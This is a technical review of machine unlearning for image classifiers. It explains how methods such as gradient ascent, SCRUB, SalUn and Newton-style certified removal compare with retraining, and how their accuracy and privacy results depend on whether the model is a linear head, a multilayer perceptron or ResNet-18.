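# How the performance of machine unlearning methods depends on model architecture, from linear heads to ResNet-18

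## What unlearning methods try to match, and the three kinds of model they are tested on

Machine unlearning is the task of changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain examples had never been in its training data. Much of the interest comes from data-protection law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased, but a company that deletes someone's photographs from its servers may still be running an image classifier trained on them. Engineers also want to remove the effects of wrong labels, outdated records and examples planted by an attacker. Retraining without the unwanted examples is the obvious solution, but retraining a large network for every request takes too much computation, so researchers have proposed many methods that require less. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) counted 49 papers on unlearning for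 deep image classifiers in leading venues between 2019 and 2024.

Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Unlearn*, their benchmark of 18 methods, that early work dealt mainly with linear models. Newer papers report results mostly on deep networks, often an 18-layer image classifier named ResNet-18. The method that performs best on one kind of model may not perform best on another.

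### The task and its reference point

A deletion request splits the training set D into the forget set D_f, the examples whose influence must be removed, and the retain set D_r, the remaining examples. The original model, with parameters θ_o, was trained on all of D. The retrained model has the same architecture but is trained from scratch on D_r alone. Unlearning methods try to match the retrained model because it cannot depend on examples that were absent from its training. An unlearning method starts from θ_o and produces new parameters θ_u with a fraction of the computation that retraining requires.

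Training involves chance (the initial weights, the order of the batches), so "the retrained model" is really a distribution over models. Li and colleagues define exact unlearning as θ_u having the same distribution as a retrained model. Approximate unlearning allows the probability of an outcome under unlearning to be at most e^ε times its probability under retraining, plus a small constant δ. Most methods used on deep networks come with no proof of such a bound, so researchers run both the method and the retraining, then measure the gap to retraining, which is the distance between the two models on some chosen quantity.

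The reference has its critics. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, recount two objections from earlier work. Training on two datasets with no example in common can lead to almost the same weights, so landing on the retrained weights does not prove that a method removed anything. And retraining with other settings leads to a different model, so missing one particular retrained model does not prove failure. Most studies compare behaviour and not weights, which takes some of the force out of the first objection. (Cadet and colleagues did measure distances between weights as well, and none of their methods came consistently close to the retrained ones.)

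The second objection stands because the training recipe also affects a model's behaviour. In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026), the original ResNet-18 trained for 50 epochs (passes through the data) and reached 89.87% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. The retrained model trained for 35 epochs and reached 85.91%. Some of that four-point drop may come from the shorter training rather than the missing data.

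### Random examples and whole classes

The retrained model's accuracy on the forget set depends on what that set contains. If D_f is a random sample of D, its images are like any other new images to the retrained model, so accuracy on them is close to test accuracy. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that a ResNet-18 retrained without a random tenth of CIFAR-10 correctly classified 94.76% of the forget set and 94.26% of the test set. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 finer classes, Cadet and colleagues found that the retrained ResNet-18 scored 55% on both sets, while the original model scored 98% on the forget set.

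If D_f is a whole class, the retrained model is trained without that label and does not predict it. Its forget accuracy is therefore zero, as Fan and colleagues found when they removed single classes from CIFAR-10. The target forget accuracy for the same dataset and network is thus about 95% in one experiment and 0% in the other.

Forget accuracy should therefore be as low as possible when the forget set is a whole class, but not when it is a random sample, because conspicuous mistakes on the sample reveal that it was deleted. Kurmanji and colleagues encountered this problem in an intermediate case, when they removed 100 images of one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18. After their method SCRUB had raised the error on those images, an attacker could tell forgotten images from unseen ones 78% of the time, compared with 65% for the original model and 54% for the retrained one. Maximizing error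 is sensible only when the labels are harmful or wrong, and removing the effect of such labels is a different task from protecting the person who asked for deletion.

### The methods that recur

L_r(θ) and L_f(θ) are the average cross-entropy losses on the retain set and the forget set. Cross-entropy is large when a model gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient ∇L points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and η is the step size. Every method below starts at θ_o.

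Fine-tuning is ordinary training, continued for a few epochs on the retain set alone:

θ ← θ − η ∇L_r(θ)

The rule does not use the forget set. The hope is that the network will forget data it no longer trains on, as networks tend to do when they are trained on a new task.

Gradient ascent climbs the loss on the forget set:

θ ← θ + η ∇L_f(θ)

This is very fast because D_f is small. In Fan and colleagues' random-removal test, it took 0.13 minutes, while retraining took 43. But the rule does nothing to preserve accuracy on other data, and too many steps ruin the model.

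NegGrad+, which Kurmanji and colleagues put forward as a stronger baseline, combines the two:

θ ← θ − η [α ∇L_r(θ) − (1 − α) ∇L_f(θ)]

With α = 1 it is fine-tuning, and with α = 0 it is gradient ascent. Useful values of α can be very close to 1, and *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (Alon and Dar, 2025) searches up to 0.9999.

The random-labels method gives every forget example a label drawn at random and then trains on these examples together with the retain set. If L̃_f is the loss on the relabelled forget set, the rule in its simplest form is

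θ ← θ − η [∇L_r(θ) + ∇L̃_f(θ)]

SalUn (Fan et al.) applies random labelling to only part of the network. It computes the gradient of the forget-set loss, ∇L_f, at the original weights θ_o, and updates only the weights where this gradient is largest in absolute value. Setting the threshold at the median, so that half of the weights can change, worked well enough to become the default.

SCRUB keeps a frozen copy of the original model, the "teacher", and trains a second copy, the "student". The objective has three terms: one keeps the student's output probabilities close to the teacher's on the retain set, one is the usual loss L_r, and one pushes the student's probabilities away from the teacher's on the forget set. Optimizing all three at once made the loss oscillate, so Kurmanji and colleagues alternate between an epoch on the forget set and an epoch on the retain set, then finish with extra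 retain epochs. For privacy uses, they add a "rewind" step, which saves the model after each epoch and goes back to the one whose error on the forget set best matches the final model's error on held-out images from the same classes as the forget set.

Influence and Newton updates replace the many small steps with a single large one. A Newton update on the retain loss is

θ_u = θ_o − (H_r + λI)⁻¹ ∇L_r(θ_o)

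where H_r is the matrix of second derivatives of L_r, which describes the curvature of the loss, and λ is damping, a positive constant on the diagonal that makes the matrix safe to invert. The influence version that Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, derive uses the curvature H of the loss on all of D. If θ_o is an exact minimum of that loss, the pull of the two sets balances, so that N_r ∇L_r = −N_f ∇L_f, with N_r and N_f the sizes of the sets. The influence step then comes to (N_f / N_r) H⁻¹ ∇L_f(θ_o), which is gradient ascent with its direction and length corrected for curvature. The derivation needs a true minimum and a curvature that hardly changes over the length of the step. It also needs H⁻¹, and for a network with 11 million weights H has more than 10¹⁴ entries, so Jia and colleagues approximate its effect from first-order gradients.

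### Measures, and how an average gap ranks methods

Studies nearly always report accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and the test set. Some report "unlearning accuracy", which is 100% minus forget accuracy. Jia and colleagues stress that the goal is closeness to the retrained model, so a higher unlearning accuracy is not in itself better.

A fourth measure is membership inference, an attack that tries to work out which examples were in the training data. Alon and Dar use a simple version, a logistic regression that tries to separate the forget examples from an equal number of test examples from the same classes, using only the unlearned model's loss on each example. The ideal accuracy is 50%, which is no better than guessing. Jia and colleagues instead report the share of the forget set that the attack classifies as never trained on. The target for this share is whatever the retrained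 model scores, which in the ResNet-18 experiments of Fan and colleagues was about 13% for random removal and 100% for removal of a class. Both quantities appear in tables under the heading "MIA", but they are not comparable. Kurmanji and colleagues adapted a stronger attack, which trains many extra models to learn which scores are typical of each example.

No one measure is enough. Fine-tuning, for instance, can match the retrained model's test accuracy almost perfectly and leave the forget set as recognizable as before. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports this pattern for ResNet-18 on two larger datasets, where methods that kept test accuracy high often left a larger membership signal. Fan and colleagues therefore average the gaps. For each measure they take the absolute difference between the unlearned and the retrained model, and the mean of these differences is the average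 gap. With invented numbers, in per cent:

| Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | Average gap | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 90 | 100 | 90 | 50 | 0 | – |
| Method A | 98 | 100 | 91 | 60 | (8 + 0 + 1 + 10) / 4 = 4.75 | 2 |
| Method B | 91 | 96 | 86 | 51 | (1 + 4 + 4 + 1) / 4 = 2.5 | 1 |
| Method C | 70 | 99 | 88 | 55 | (20 + 1 + 2 + 5) / 4 = 7.0 | 3 |

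Method C ranks last despite having the lowest forget accuracy, because that accuracy is 20 points away from the retrained model's. Without the attack column, A and B tie at 3.0.

The choice of measures matters as much in real results. In the random-removal test of Fan and colleagues, random labelling came last of nine methods, with an average gap of 7.15. Almost all of that came from a 24-point gap in membership inference; on forget accuracy alone it ranked third. The ranking also changed when they removed a class from the same network. Random labelling rose to fifth, with a gap of 3.20, and gradient ascent fell from eighth to last, with a gap of 28.87, because its accuracy on the retain set had dropped to 39%. Since the order of methods can change while the architecture stays the same, any comparison between architectures has to hold the removal task and the measures fixed.

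Dataset averages also hide differences on individual images. If an unlearned model misclassifies one forgotten image and the retrained model misclassifies a different one, their accuracies are the same. Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds*, ran unlearning and retraining many times and compared the outputs image by image. Leading methods with a small gap from retraining on dataset averages still had a large gap on individual images.

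### Linear head, MLP and ResNet-18

A linear head is a single layer of weights applied to fixed features. For an input x, it computes the class scores Wφ(x) + b, where φ(x) is the feature vector, and training changes only W and b. With 512 features and ten classes, the head has 5,130 parameters. Cross-entropy is convex in W and b, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and adding weight decay (a penalty on large weights) makes the minimum unique. Retraining without the deleted data therefore has only one solution, which is why a closed-form update can come close to it.

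The effect of unlearning in the head depends on which data trained φ. If φ was trained on other data, the forget set shaped only W and b. *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses a similar setup, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet with its last few layers made linear. If the network behind φ was trained on the forget set, even a perfect deletion in the head leaves the features unchanged. The unlearning method in *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) relies on a helper model, and small convolutional networks that took the images directly as input worked well as helpers. But when the helper was trained on frozen features from the original network, accuracy on the forget set stayed near-perfect, more than 50 points above retraining in the affected classes.

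A multilayer perceptron (MLP) puts one or more hidden layers, each followed by a simple nonlinear function, between input and output. Alon and Dar use one that flattens a CIFAR-10 image into 3,072 numbers and passes them through hidden layers of up to 6,144 and 3,072 units. The loss is no longer convex, and its minimum is not unique, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the function. The hidden layers also learn their features from the training data, including the forget set.

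ResNet-18 has a first convolutional layer, sixteen more in four stages of growing width (64, 128, 256 and 512 channels), and a final linear layer. Skip connections add each block's input to its output. Batch normalization layers between the convolutions rescale every channel, using the mean and variance of the current batch during training and running averages of these statistics at inference. The layers store the running averages during training, but gradient steps do not update them. Size does not set ResNet-18 apart, since the full-width MLP of Alon and Dar has about 38 million weights, more than three times as many.

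| | Linear head | Plain MLP | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex training loss | yes | no | no |
| Unique minimum | yes, with weight decay | no | no |
| Features learned from the forget set | no, if they come from other data | yes | yes |
| Running statistics | none in the head | none | yes |

Moving from an MLP to ResNet-18 adds convolution, depth, skip connections and batch normalization at once, so a difference in their results does not by itself identify the cause. The ResNet-18 used also varies between papers. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* describes the common adaptation for small images, which replaces the standard 7×7 first convolution with a 3×3 one and removes early pooling, whereas *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* (2025) lists the 7×7 layer. Kurmanji and colleagues trained their ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 before CIFAR-10, so some of what its features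 encode was learned before the model saw the forget set.

People use "linear probe" to mean two different things. One is a classifier trained on frozen features for practical use, which unlearning then changes directly. We call this a "linear head". The other is a tool for measuring unlearning. After unlearning a whole network, a researcher fits a new linear classifier to its internal features to see whether the forgotten information is still there. We use "linear probe" only in this second sense. It belongs to a family of feature-level tests that includes *RULER* (2026), which examines the activations just before the output layer, and *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026).

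### Does the order of methods stay the same?

*Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes "architecture overfitting", where gains hold for only one network, as a common failure of unlearning papers. It tests two ResNets on CIFAR-10, an MLP and a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, and two MLPs on census records. Because it doesn't test a ResNet and an MLP on the same dataset, comparing the two architectures also means comparing different data. Alon and Dar avoid this problem by testing both ResNet-18 and a three-layer MLP on CIFAR-10, with 200 images to forget in each case. They also tune every method separately for each network, because settings that suit one network can make a method perform very badly on another.

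The privacy results of Kurmanji and colleagues show how much settings matter. When they removed some images of one class from a ResNet-18, the attack succeeded 78% of the time against SCRUB and 60% against Bad Teacher, a rival method. The order reversed on All-CNN, a plain convolutional network, with 54% for SCRUB and 78% for Bad Teacher. Switching on the rewind lowered SCRUB's figure on ResNet-18 to 59%, about level with Bad Teacher, so the reversal that had looked like a clear effect of architecture disappeared.

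The first question is whether the methods rank in the same order on a linear head, an MLP and ResNet-18 when the task, measures and tuning effort are the same. The second is which failures depend on the architecture, meaning that a method comes close to retraining on one kind of model but falls well short of it on another with comparable tuning.

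## Linear heads: why deletion is nearly exact

Deleting examples from a linear head's training data moves the single minimum of its loss, usually by a small distance. Retraining finds the new minimum, but a method that uses the slope and curvature of the retain-set loss can compute it exactly or almost exactly without retraining.

### One step to the new minimum

Near the original parameters θ_o, a second-order Taylor expansion approximates the retain loss after a step s:

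L_r(θ_o + s) ≈ L_r(θ_o) + ∇L_r(θ_o)ᵀ s + ½ sᵀ H_r s

For a convex loss with weight decay, the curvature matrix H_r has only positive eigenvalues, so the right-hand side has exactly one minimum. At that minimum the derivative with respect to s is zero, which means ∇L_r(θ_o) + H_r s = 0, and therefore

s = −H_r⁻¹ ∇L_r(θ_o)

This is the Newton update without damping. A linear head does not need damping because weight decay already adds a positive constant to the diagonal of H_r. With a hidden layer, however, some directions may have zero or negative curvature.

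The expansion omits third-order and higher terms. Squared loss on a linear model has no such terms, so the expansion equals the loss and the step reaches the retrained solution exactly, however large the forget set. Cross-entropy has these terms, so the step misses the retrained solution by an amount that depends on how much the curvature changes over the step.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a model has one parameter w and fits the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6 by minimizing the sum of (w − x)². The best w is the mean, 3. Without the 6, the mean is 2, and this is the retrained answer. At w = 3 the gradient on the three retained points is 2(3 − 1) + 2(3 − 2) + 2(3 − 3) = 6. Each retained point contributes a curvature of 2, which makes 6 in total. The Newton update is 3 − 6/6 = 2. (The curvature has to come from the retained points. Dividing by the total for all four, which is 8, would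 give 2.25.)

With a step size of 1/6, the first step of gradient ascent on the deleted point also moves from 3 to 2, and the second moves to 0.67. The table compares gradient ascent with the Newton update and with fine-tuning on the retained points at a step size of 1/12.

| Steps taken | Newton | Gradient ascent | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 2.25 |
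| 3 | 2 | −1.11 | 2.13 |

The first ascent step gives the retrained solution because the gradients of the retained and deleted points cancel at the original minimum, so climbing the loss of one is the same as descending the loss of the other, and because the step size, 1/6, happens to be the inverse of the retained curvature. After that step the gradients no longer cancel, but the method has no stopping rule, and the distance from the deleted point grows by a factor of 4/3 with each step. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* shows that in linear regression every ascent step multiplies the error on the deleted example by 1 + 2η‖x_f‖², where η is the step size and x_f is the example's feature vector. Gradient ascent therefore matches retraining only if it is stopped at the right step. In a head with thousands of weights, the curvature also differs between directions, so a single step size will generally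 get even the first step wrong.

Fine-tuning, by contrast, converges to the right answer, but slowly. Since the loss has only one minimum, fine-tuning with a suitable step size must eventually reach the retrained model, and the only question is whether it does so sooner than retraining would.

### Gradient ascent and random labels in practice

These simpler methods also cause errors on examples outside the forget set. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* proves that, after gradient ascent in linear regression, the extra squared error on a retained example is roughly proportional to the square of its inner product with the deleted one, so images with similar features are affected most. In logistic regression, repeatedly training on the forget set with fresh random labels pulls the predictions towards 50% for each class, which is not what a retrained model would predict. Training on the retain set at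 the same time can correct the predictions on retained examples, but predictions on new images that resemble the forget set can still be wrong.

*Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* measured the damage from unlearning on a linear head that used features from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The forget set was a random tenth of CIFAR-10. The retrained head had 72% accuracy on both the test set and the forget set. Gradient ascent ended at about 52% on the test set and 51% on the forget set, and random labels at about 21% on both. A Newton update with an estimated curvature matrix reached 70% and 68%. The two baselines were at a disadvantage because neither could use the retain set, and random labels might do much better with retain-set training. The results also show that a membership attack proves little by itself, because the attack scored 47% against the random-labels model, close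 to the ideal 50%, although that model had lost most of its accuracy.

The Newton update in this experiment had no access to the retain set either. It estimated H_r by perturbing the weights many times and recording how the loss on the forget set changed. When the forget set was 5% of the data, the result matched retraining on every accuracy. It fell short by 2 to 4 points at 10% and by 14 or 15 points at 15%. The head used squared loss, for which a Newton update with the correct curvature is exact, so error in the curvature estimate probably caused the shortfall. Doubling the number of perturbations from 500 to 1,000 cut the shortfall at 10% to one point or less, which supports this explanation.

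### Certified removal

Classification heads usually use a logistic or cross-entropy loss, for which one Newton step leaves a small error. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, showed how to bound that error and hide what remains of it. Their model is a linear classifier that minimizes the sum of n example losses plus (μn/2)‖θ‖², where μ sets the strength of weight decay. To delete one example, they compute its gradient Δ at the trained weights, including its share of the weight decay, and set

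θ_u = θ_o + H_r⁻¹ Δ

The gradient on the retained data equals −Δ at the original minimum, so the update has a positive sign and the method needs a gradient only for the deleted example.

If θ_u were the retrained solution, the retain gradient there would be zero. The size of the gradient that remains is therefore a measure of the error, and it can be calculated without retraining. Guo and colleagues prove that for one deletion it is at most

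4γC² / (μ²(n − 1))

where C limits the gradient of any single example and γ limits how fast the curvature of the loss can change. The proof assumes feature vectors of length at most 1. For squared loss γ is zero, and so is the remaining gradient. For logistic regression C = 1 and γ = 1/4, which simplifies the bound to 1/(μ²(n − 1)). With μ = 0.01 and a million examples, that is 0.01. The retain loss has a curvature of at least μ(n − 1) in every direction, so the distance to the retrained weights is smaller again by that factor and shrinks with the square of n.

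Even a small error in deletion can reveal that the deleted example was in the training data. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a regression in which each training example has a feature that no other example has. If training starts at zero or includes weight decay, the weight for a feature is nonzero only when its example was in the data. An update that leaves this weight close to zero, but not exactly zero, therefore still shows that the example was used.

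To hide such traces, the method draws a random vector b before training and adds bᵀθ to the loss, rather than adding noise to the finished weights. If a deletion leaves a remaining gradient u, the resulting weights θ_u exactly minimize the retain loss with b − u in place of b. Someone who inspects these weights cannot easily tell whether they came from a deletion with noise b or from full retraining with noise b − u, as long as the two noise vectors are almost equally likely, which holds when the noise is large compared with u. If the remaining gradient has norm at most ε′, Gaussian noise with standard deviation cε′/ε is enough, and δ is then 1.5·e^(−c²/2).

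The result is the ε and δ bound of approximate unlearning, which compares the unlearned model with one retrained under the same kind of noise and also holds with the two models swapped. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, which Guo and colleagues use in several experiments, an outcome with a 1% chance under retraining has at most about a 2.7% chance after unlearning. This limits what any attacker can learn about the deleted example, even by inspecting the weights. It does not guarantee good accuracy, since a very noisy model could easily satisfy the bound.

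The noise can mask only a limited amount of remaining gradient. Each deletion adds to the total, and the model has to be retrained once the total exceeds that limit. The formula above overestimates the remaining gradient and would trigger retraining too early, so Guo and colleagues calculate a tighter bound from the actual data after each deletion. On a task that separates handwritten 3s from 8s, the tighter bound was several orders of magnitude lower, and the true remaining gradient was much lower still. The weights changed most when oddly shaped digits were deleted and barely changed for typical ones.

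A larger task used a million photographs of ten kinds of scene, with features from a network pretrained on other images. The classifier could handle more than 10,000 deletions before it needed retraining, but the noise and stronger weight decay that made this possible lowered test accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. A deletion took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for training.

Most of the computing time goes into the curvature matrix. For d features and n training examples, building the matrix takes time proportional to d²n and can be done in advance. Inverting it takes time proportional to d³ at each deletion, which is manageable for a few hundred or a few thousand features. Izzo and colleagues tried to reduce this computation in 2021. *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks*, by Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, describes the Izzo method as a projective residual update that uses synthetic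 data points to delete examples from linear and logistic regression.

### Large and lopsided forget sets

The bound is small for one deletion in a large dataset, but unlearning experiments often delete a tenth of the data at once. When a single Newton step removes m examples, the bound of Guo and colleagues grows with m². If the forget set is always 10% of the data, the bound on the distance to the retrained weights therefore no longer shrinks as the dataset grows. Deleting the examples one at a time, and recomputing the curvature matrix each time, makes the bound grow in proportion to m instead, but it requires m matrix inversions.

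The accuracy of deletion also depends on which examples are removed. Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, point out that real deletion requests cluster by user, jurisdiction or topic, so the retain set no longer resembles the original data. The minimum then moves further, the quadratic approximation becomes less accurate, and a certificate needs more noise. They replace the single Newton step with several, and limit each one to a region where the approximation is reliable. Their motivating experiment used a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, so it doesn't show how large the problem is for linear heads. A linear head with squared loss would have no approximation error, even after the removal of a whole class. With cross-entropy, a second or third Newton step is a precaution that takes little compute.

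### The features must not depend on the forget set

Exact deletion in the head gives the same result as retraining the full model only if the features φ were trained without the forget set. Guo and colleagues state this condition explicitly.

*Forgetting Has Neighbors* tested a method for unlearning half of the "couch" images in CIFAR-100 (the forget set) from a ResNet-56, a deeper relative of ResNet-18. The method first trains a teacher model on the 1,000 retained images most similar to the forget set. The teacher then labels the forget set with its own predictions, and the original network trains on these labels together with the retain set. Because the teacher never sees the forget set during training, its predictions should resemble those of a retrained model.

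Three of the teachers took images as input. A fourth, an MLP, took the frozen embeddings of the original network, which had been trained on all the couches. Accuracies in the table are percentages.

| Teacher | Teacher on forget set | Unlearned model on forget set | Unlearned model on test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 43.2 | 54.4 | 70.7 |
| ResNet-8 | 47.9 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
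| ResNet-56 | 42.6 | 53.3 | 70.8 |
| MLP on frozen embeddings | 98.5 | 99.4 | 71.0 |
| Retrained model, for comparison | – | 47.4 | 72.1 |

The MLP recognized almost every deleted couch without having trained on any of them. The original network had learned to place those images close to the other couches, so any classifier that recognized the retained couches would recognize the deleted ones too, even a linear head that had been updated exactly. The type of classifier is an unlikely explanation, because the three image-based teachers differ greatly in size and gave nearly the same results. Test accuracy did not reveal the problem, since the model that failed to forget scored highest of the four.

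When features have to come from private data, Guo and colleagues offer a compromise: they train the feature network with differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single example can change the result much. The ε of the features and the ε of the head add up to the ε guaranteed for the whole model. On photographs of house numbers, with a total ε of about 0.1, this combination reached 71.2% test accuracy, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy. The head can use much less noise than the features, and it partly corrects for the noise in them.

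### Mixed-linear networks

A head on fixed features has limited accuracy because its features cannot adapt to the new task. Golatkar and colleagues proposed a model that adapts more of the network but keeps deletion quadratic. They divide the data into core data, which nobody will ask to delete, and user data, which may have to go. Ordinary training on the core data produces weights θ_c. The user data then trains a second set of weights, u, which enters the model only through a linear term:

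f(x) = f_c(x) + ∇f_c(x) · u

Here f_c(x) is the output of the core network and ∇f_c(x) is its derivative with respect to the network's weights. The model is a first-order approximation of fine-tuning the network. The derivative stays fixed while u is trained, so its entries serve as a very long list of fixed features. If u covers only the final layer, the derivative is φ(x) and the model is an ordinary linear head. Covering more layers makes the model more flexible.

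With squared loss and weight decay, the loss is quadratic in u, so one Newton step is exact in principle. But H_r is too large to store when u has millions of entries, so Golatkar and colleagues find the step v = H_r⁻¹g, where g is the retain gradient, by minimizing ½vᵀH_r v − gᵀv with stochastic gradient descent. This needs only products of the derivative with a vector, which a modified forward pass can compute. The resulting step is approximate, so they add noise to the weights afterwards. Deleting all the user data only requires setting u to zero.

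They tested the method on a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, replacing its activation functions with a variant better suited to the linear approximation. On several image datasets, the model's accuracy was comparable to that of a fully fine-tuned network and better than that of a linear head alone. They then removed 10% of the training data in ten requests. Each request took two or three passes through the data, compared with 50 for retraining. The resulting model closely matched a retrained one on accuracy, on a membership attack and on the time it took to relearn the deleted images.

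As with the features, the core weights must come only from data that will never be deleted. A ResNet that learns all its weights from the user's images does not meet this condition, and Golatkar and colleagues describe efficient deletion from such networks as unsolved.

Two papers from 2025 used mixed-linear networks to test updates that work without the retain set. *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* trained a ResNet-18, with its last few layers made linear, on CIFAR-100. After 10% of the data was removed, accuracy on the forget set was 63.9% for the retrained model, 64.9% for a Newton update with the true curvature, and 61.2% for one with estimated curvature. With 20% removed, the figures were 62.6%, 59.3% and 63.2%. In the 20% case, the update with estimated curvature was closer to retraining on the forget set, but its accuracy on the retain set was 70%, more than four points above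 retraining, so it was not a closer match overall.

Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, calculate the curvature from a surrogate dataset that resembles the unavailable training data. After they removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10 from a mixed-linear network, accuracy was nearly the same on the forget set (86.8%) and the test set (85.2%), as it should be. After they removed a whole class, the network still gave the old label to 5.1% of that class's images, against a target of zero. With the curvature of the original data, the figure was 4.2%.

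### Adding convolutional layers

Basaran and colleagues also ran their update on three models of increasing depth. The first is a single linear layer on ResNet-18 features, and the other two put one and two convolutional layers before the linear layer. Each cell gives test accuracy, then forget accuracy, on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| Model | Retrained | Newton, original data | Newton, surrogate data |
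|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | 76.9 / 77.8 | 77.3 / 77.2 | 77.2 / 77.3 |
| One convolution + linear | 79.8 / 78.4 | 78.4 / 78.1 | 78.1 / 77.5 |
| Two convolutions + linear | 80.3 / 81.2 | 81.4 / 81.7 | 80.5 / 81.1 |

Every accuracy was within 1.7 points of retraining, and the gap did not grow steadily with depth. A membership attack also scored within about two points of 50% on all three models. On these measures, a Newton update seems to work even without convexity, at least in a shallow network with a random forget set.

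The certificate does not apply when the loss is nonconvex, because its proof requires convexity. It has problems even for the linear layer. Basaran and colleagues choose the constants in their bound by hand, and they set the lower limit on the curvature to 1.01 and the upper limit to 1, although a lower limit cannot exceed an upper one. They also set δ = 1 by default, which makes the guarantee hold for any two models. The table is therefore evidence about accuracy but not about provable deletion.

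The deeper models look worse on the "forget score", a stricter measure of how closely the unlearned model's predictions match those of a retrained one, with higher scores being better. With the noise each method calls for, the score was 0.08 for the model with one convolutional layer and 0.04 for the model with two, regardless of which data were used to compute the curvature. The average accuracies showed no such decline.

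## Multilayer perceptrons: what a hidden layer breaks

A linear head multiplies each weight by a fixed feature. In a multilayer perceptron, the weights of one layer multiply outputs that depend on the weights of the previous layer, and these products make the loss nonconvex. As a result, one Newton update no longer produces the retrained model, even with squared loss, and the retrained model is no longer unique.

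### The smallest two-layer model

A model with two weights, f = ab, is enough to show the problem. Here a stands for the hidden layer and b for the output layer. Training on all the data produced a = b = 1, so the model outputs 1, but the output that best fits the retain data is 0.8. The retain loss is (ab − 0.8)². At a = b = 1, its gradient is (0.4, 0.4), and its curvature matrix has 2 on the diagonal and 2.4 off it. The matrix has eigenvalue 4.4 in the direction where both weights grow together and −0.4 in the direction where one grows while the other shrinks.

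A Newton update splits the gradient along these directions and divides each part by its eigenvalue. Here the whole gradient lies in the first direction, so each weight falls by 0.4/4.4 = 0.091 and the output becomes 0.909² = 0.826. A linear model, f = w, would move from 1 to exactly 0.8, because its curvature is the same everywhere. (A second Newton update brings ab to 0.8006, so repeating the step soon removes this particular error.)

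The negative eigenvalue did no harm only because the gradient had no component along its eigenvector. In a larger network, the gradient usually has some component along every eigenvector. Dividing a component by a negative eigenvalue reverses that part of the step, so it increases the loss. Dividing by an eigenvalue close to zero makes that part very large. Damping guards against both problems by adding a constant to every eigenvalue. With damping of 1, the eigenvalues become 5.4 and 0.6. Both are positive, but the useful part of the step also shrinks, and the output stops at 0.857.

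| Starting point | Output after an undamped step | Output with damping of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, w = 1 | 0.800 | 0.867 |
| a = 1, b = 1 | 0.826 | 0.857 |
| a = 2, b = 0.5 | 0.826 | 0.820 |

The networks in the last two rows start from the same function, since ab = 1 in both, but damping gives them different outputs. Damping penalizes distance between weights, so its effect depends on how a network splits the function between its layers.

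The retrained model is ambiguous for the same reason. Every pair with ab = 0.8 fits the retain data perfectly, so retraining could end at (0.894, 0.894), (2, 0.4) or (−1, −0.8). The undamped step ended at (0.909, 0.909), which is 0.02 from the first solution and 1.2 from the second, although those two retrained models give the same output. Distance between weights is therefore no longer a clear measure of success, but comparing outputs still works. Weight decay would narrow the choice to two solutions with a = b, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. Minimum-norm unlearning resolves the ambiguity by making the smallest-norm solution the target.

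### Error bounds without convexity

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, tried to extend certified removal to nonconvex losses. If θ_r stands for the retrained weights, the error of an undamped Newton update is at most

‖θ_u − θ_r‖ ≤ (M/2) · ‖H_r⁻¹‖ · ‖θ_o − θ_r‖²

where M limits how fast the curvature can change. The factor ‖H_r⁻¹‖ is one divided by the eigenvalue closest to zero, so for a nonconvex loss it can be arbitrarily large. Damping brings it down to 1/(λ + λ_min), where λ_min is the lowest eigenvalue, provided that λ is large enough to make the sum positive. To limit the last factor, Zhang and colleagues keep the weight vector within length C throughout training, so that no two models can be more than 2C apart. The two bounds are then

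convex loss: 2MC² / (λ + λ_min)

nonconvex loss: 2C(MC + λ) / (λ + λ_min)

The convex bound can fall well below 2C if the curvature is strong. The nonconvex bound is always at least 2C, because λ_min is zero or negative and the fraction multiplying 2C is therefore at least 1. The length limit already ensures that the original model is within 2C of the retrained one. In the nonconvex case, the theorem therefore gives no stronger guarantee for the unlearned model than the length limit gives for the original model.

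The measured distances fit this reading. For All-CNN on CIFAR-10, with C = 20, the computed bound fell from about 35,000 without damping to 43.8 with damping of 10,000, but the actual distance between the unlearned and retrained weights only fell from 26.5 to 26.2. Damping that strong barely changes the original weights, so most of the 26.2 must be the distance between the original and retrained models. That distance may be due as much to two training runs ending at different weights as to the missing data.

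A certificate also requires adding noise in proportion to the bound. Zhang and colleagues chose a noise level that preserved accuracy, then calculated the guarantee it supported. They report ε between 100 and 5,000, with δ between 0.1 and 1. Even ε = 100 allows an outcome to be more than 10⁴³ times as likely after unlearning as after retraining, so the certificate rules out almost nothing. They also set M to 1 and λ_min to 0 by hand, which they acknowledge makes the calculated guarantee imprecise.

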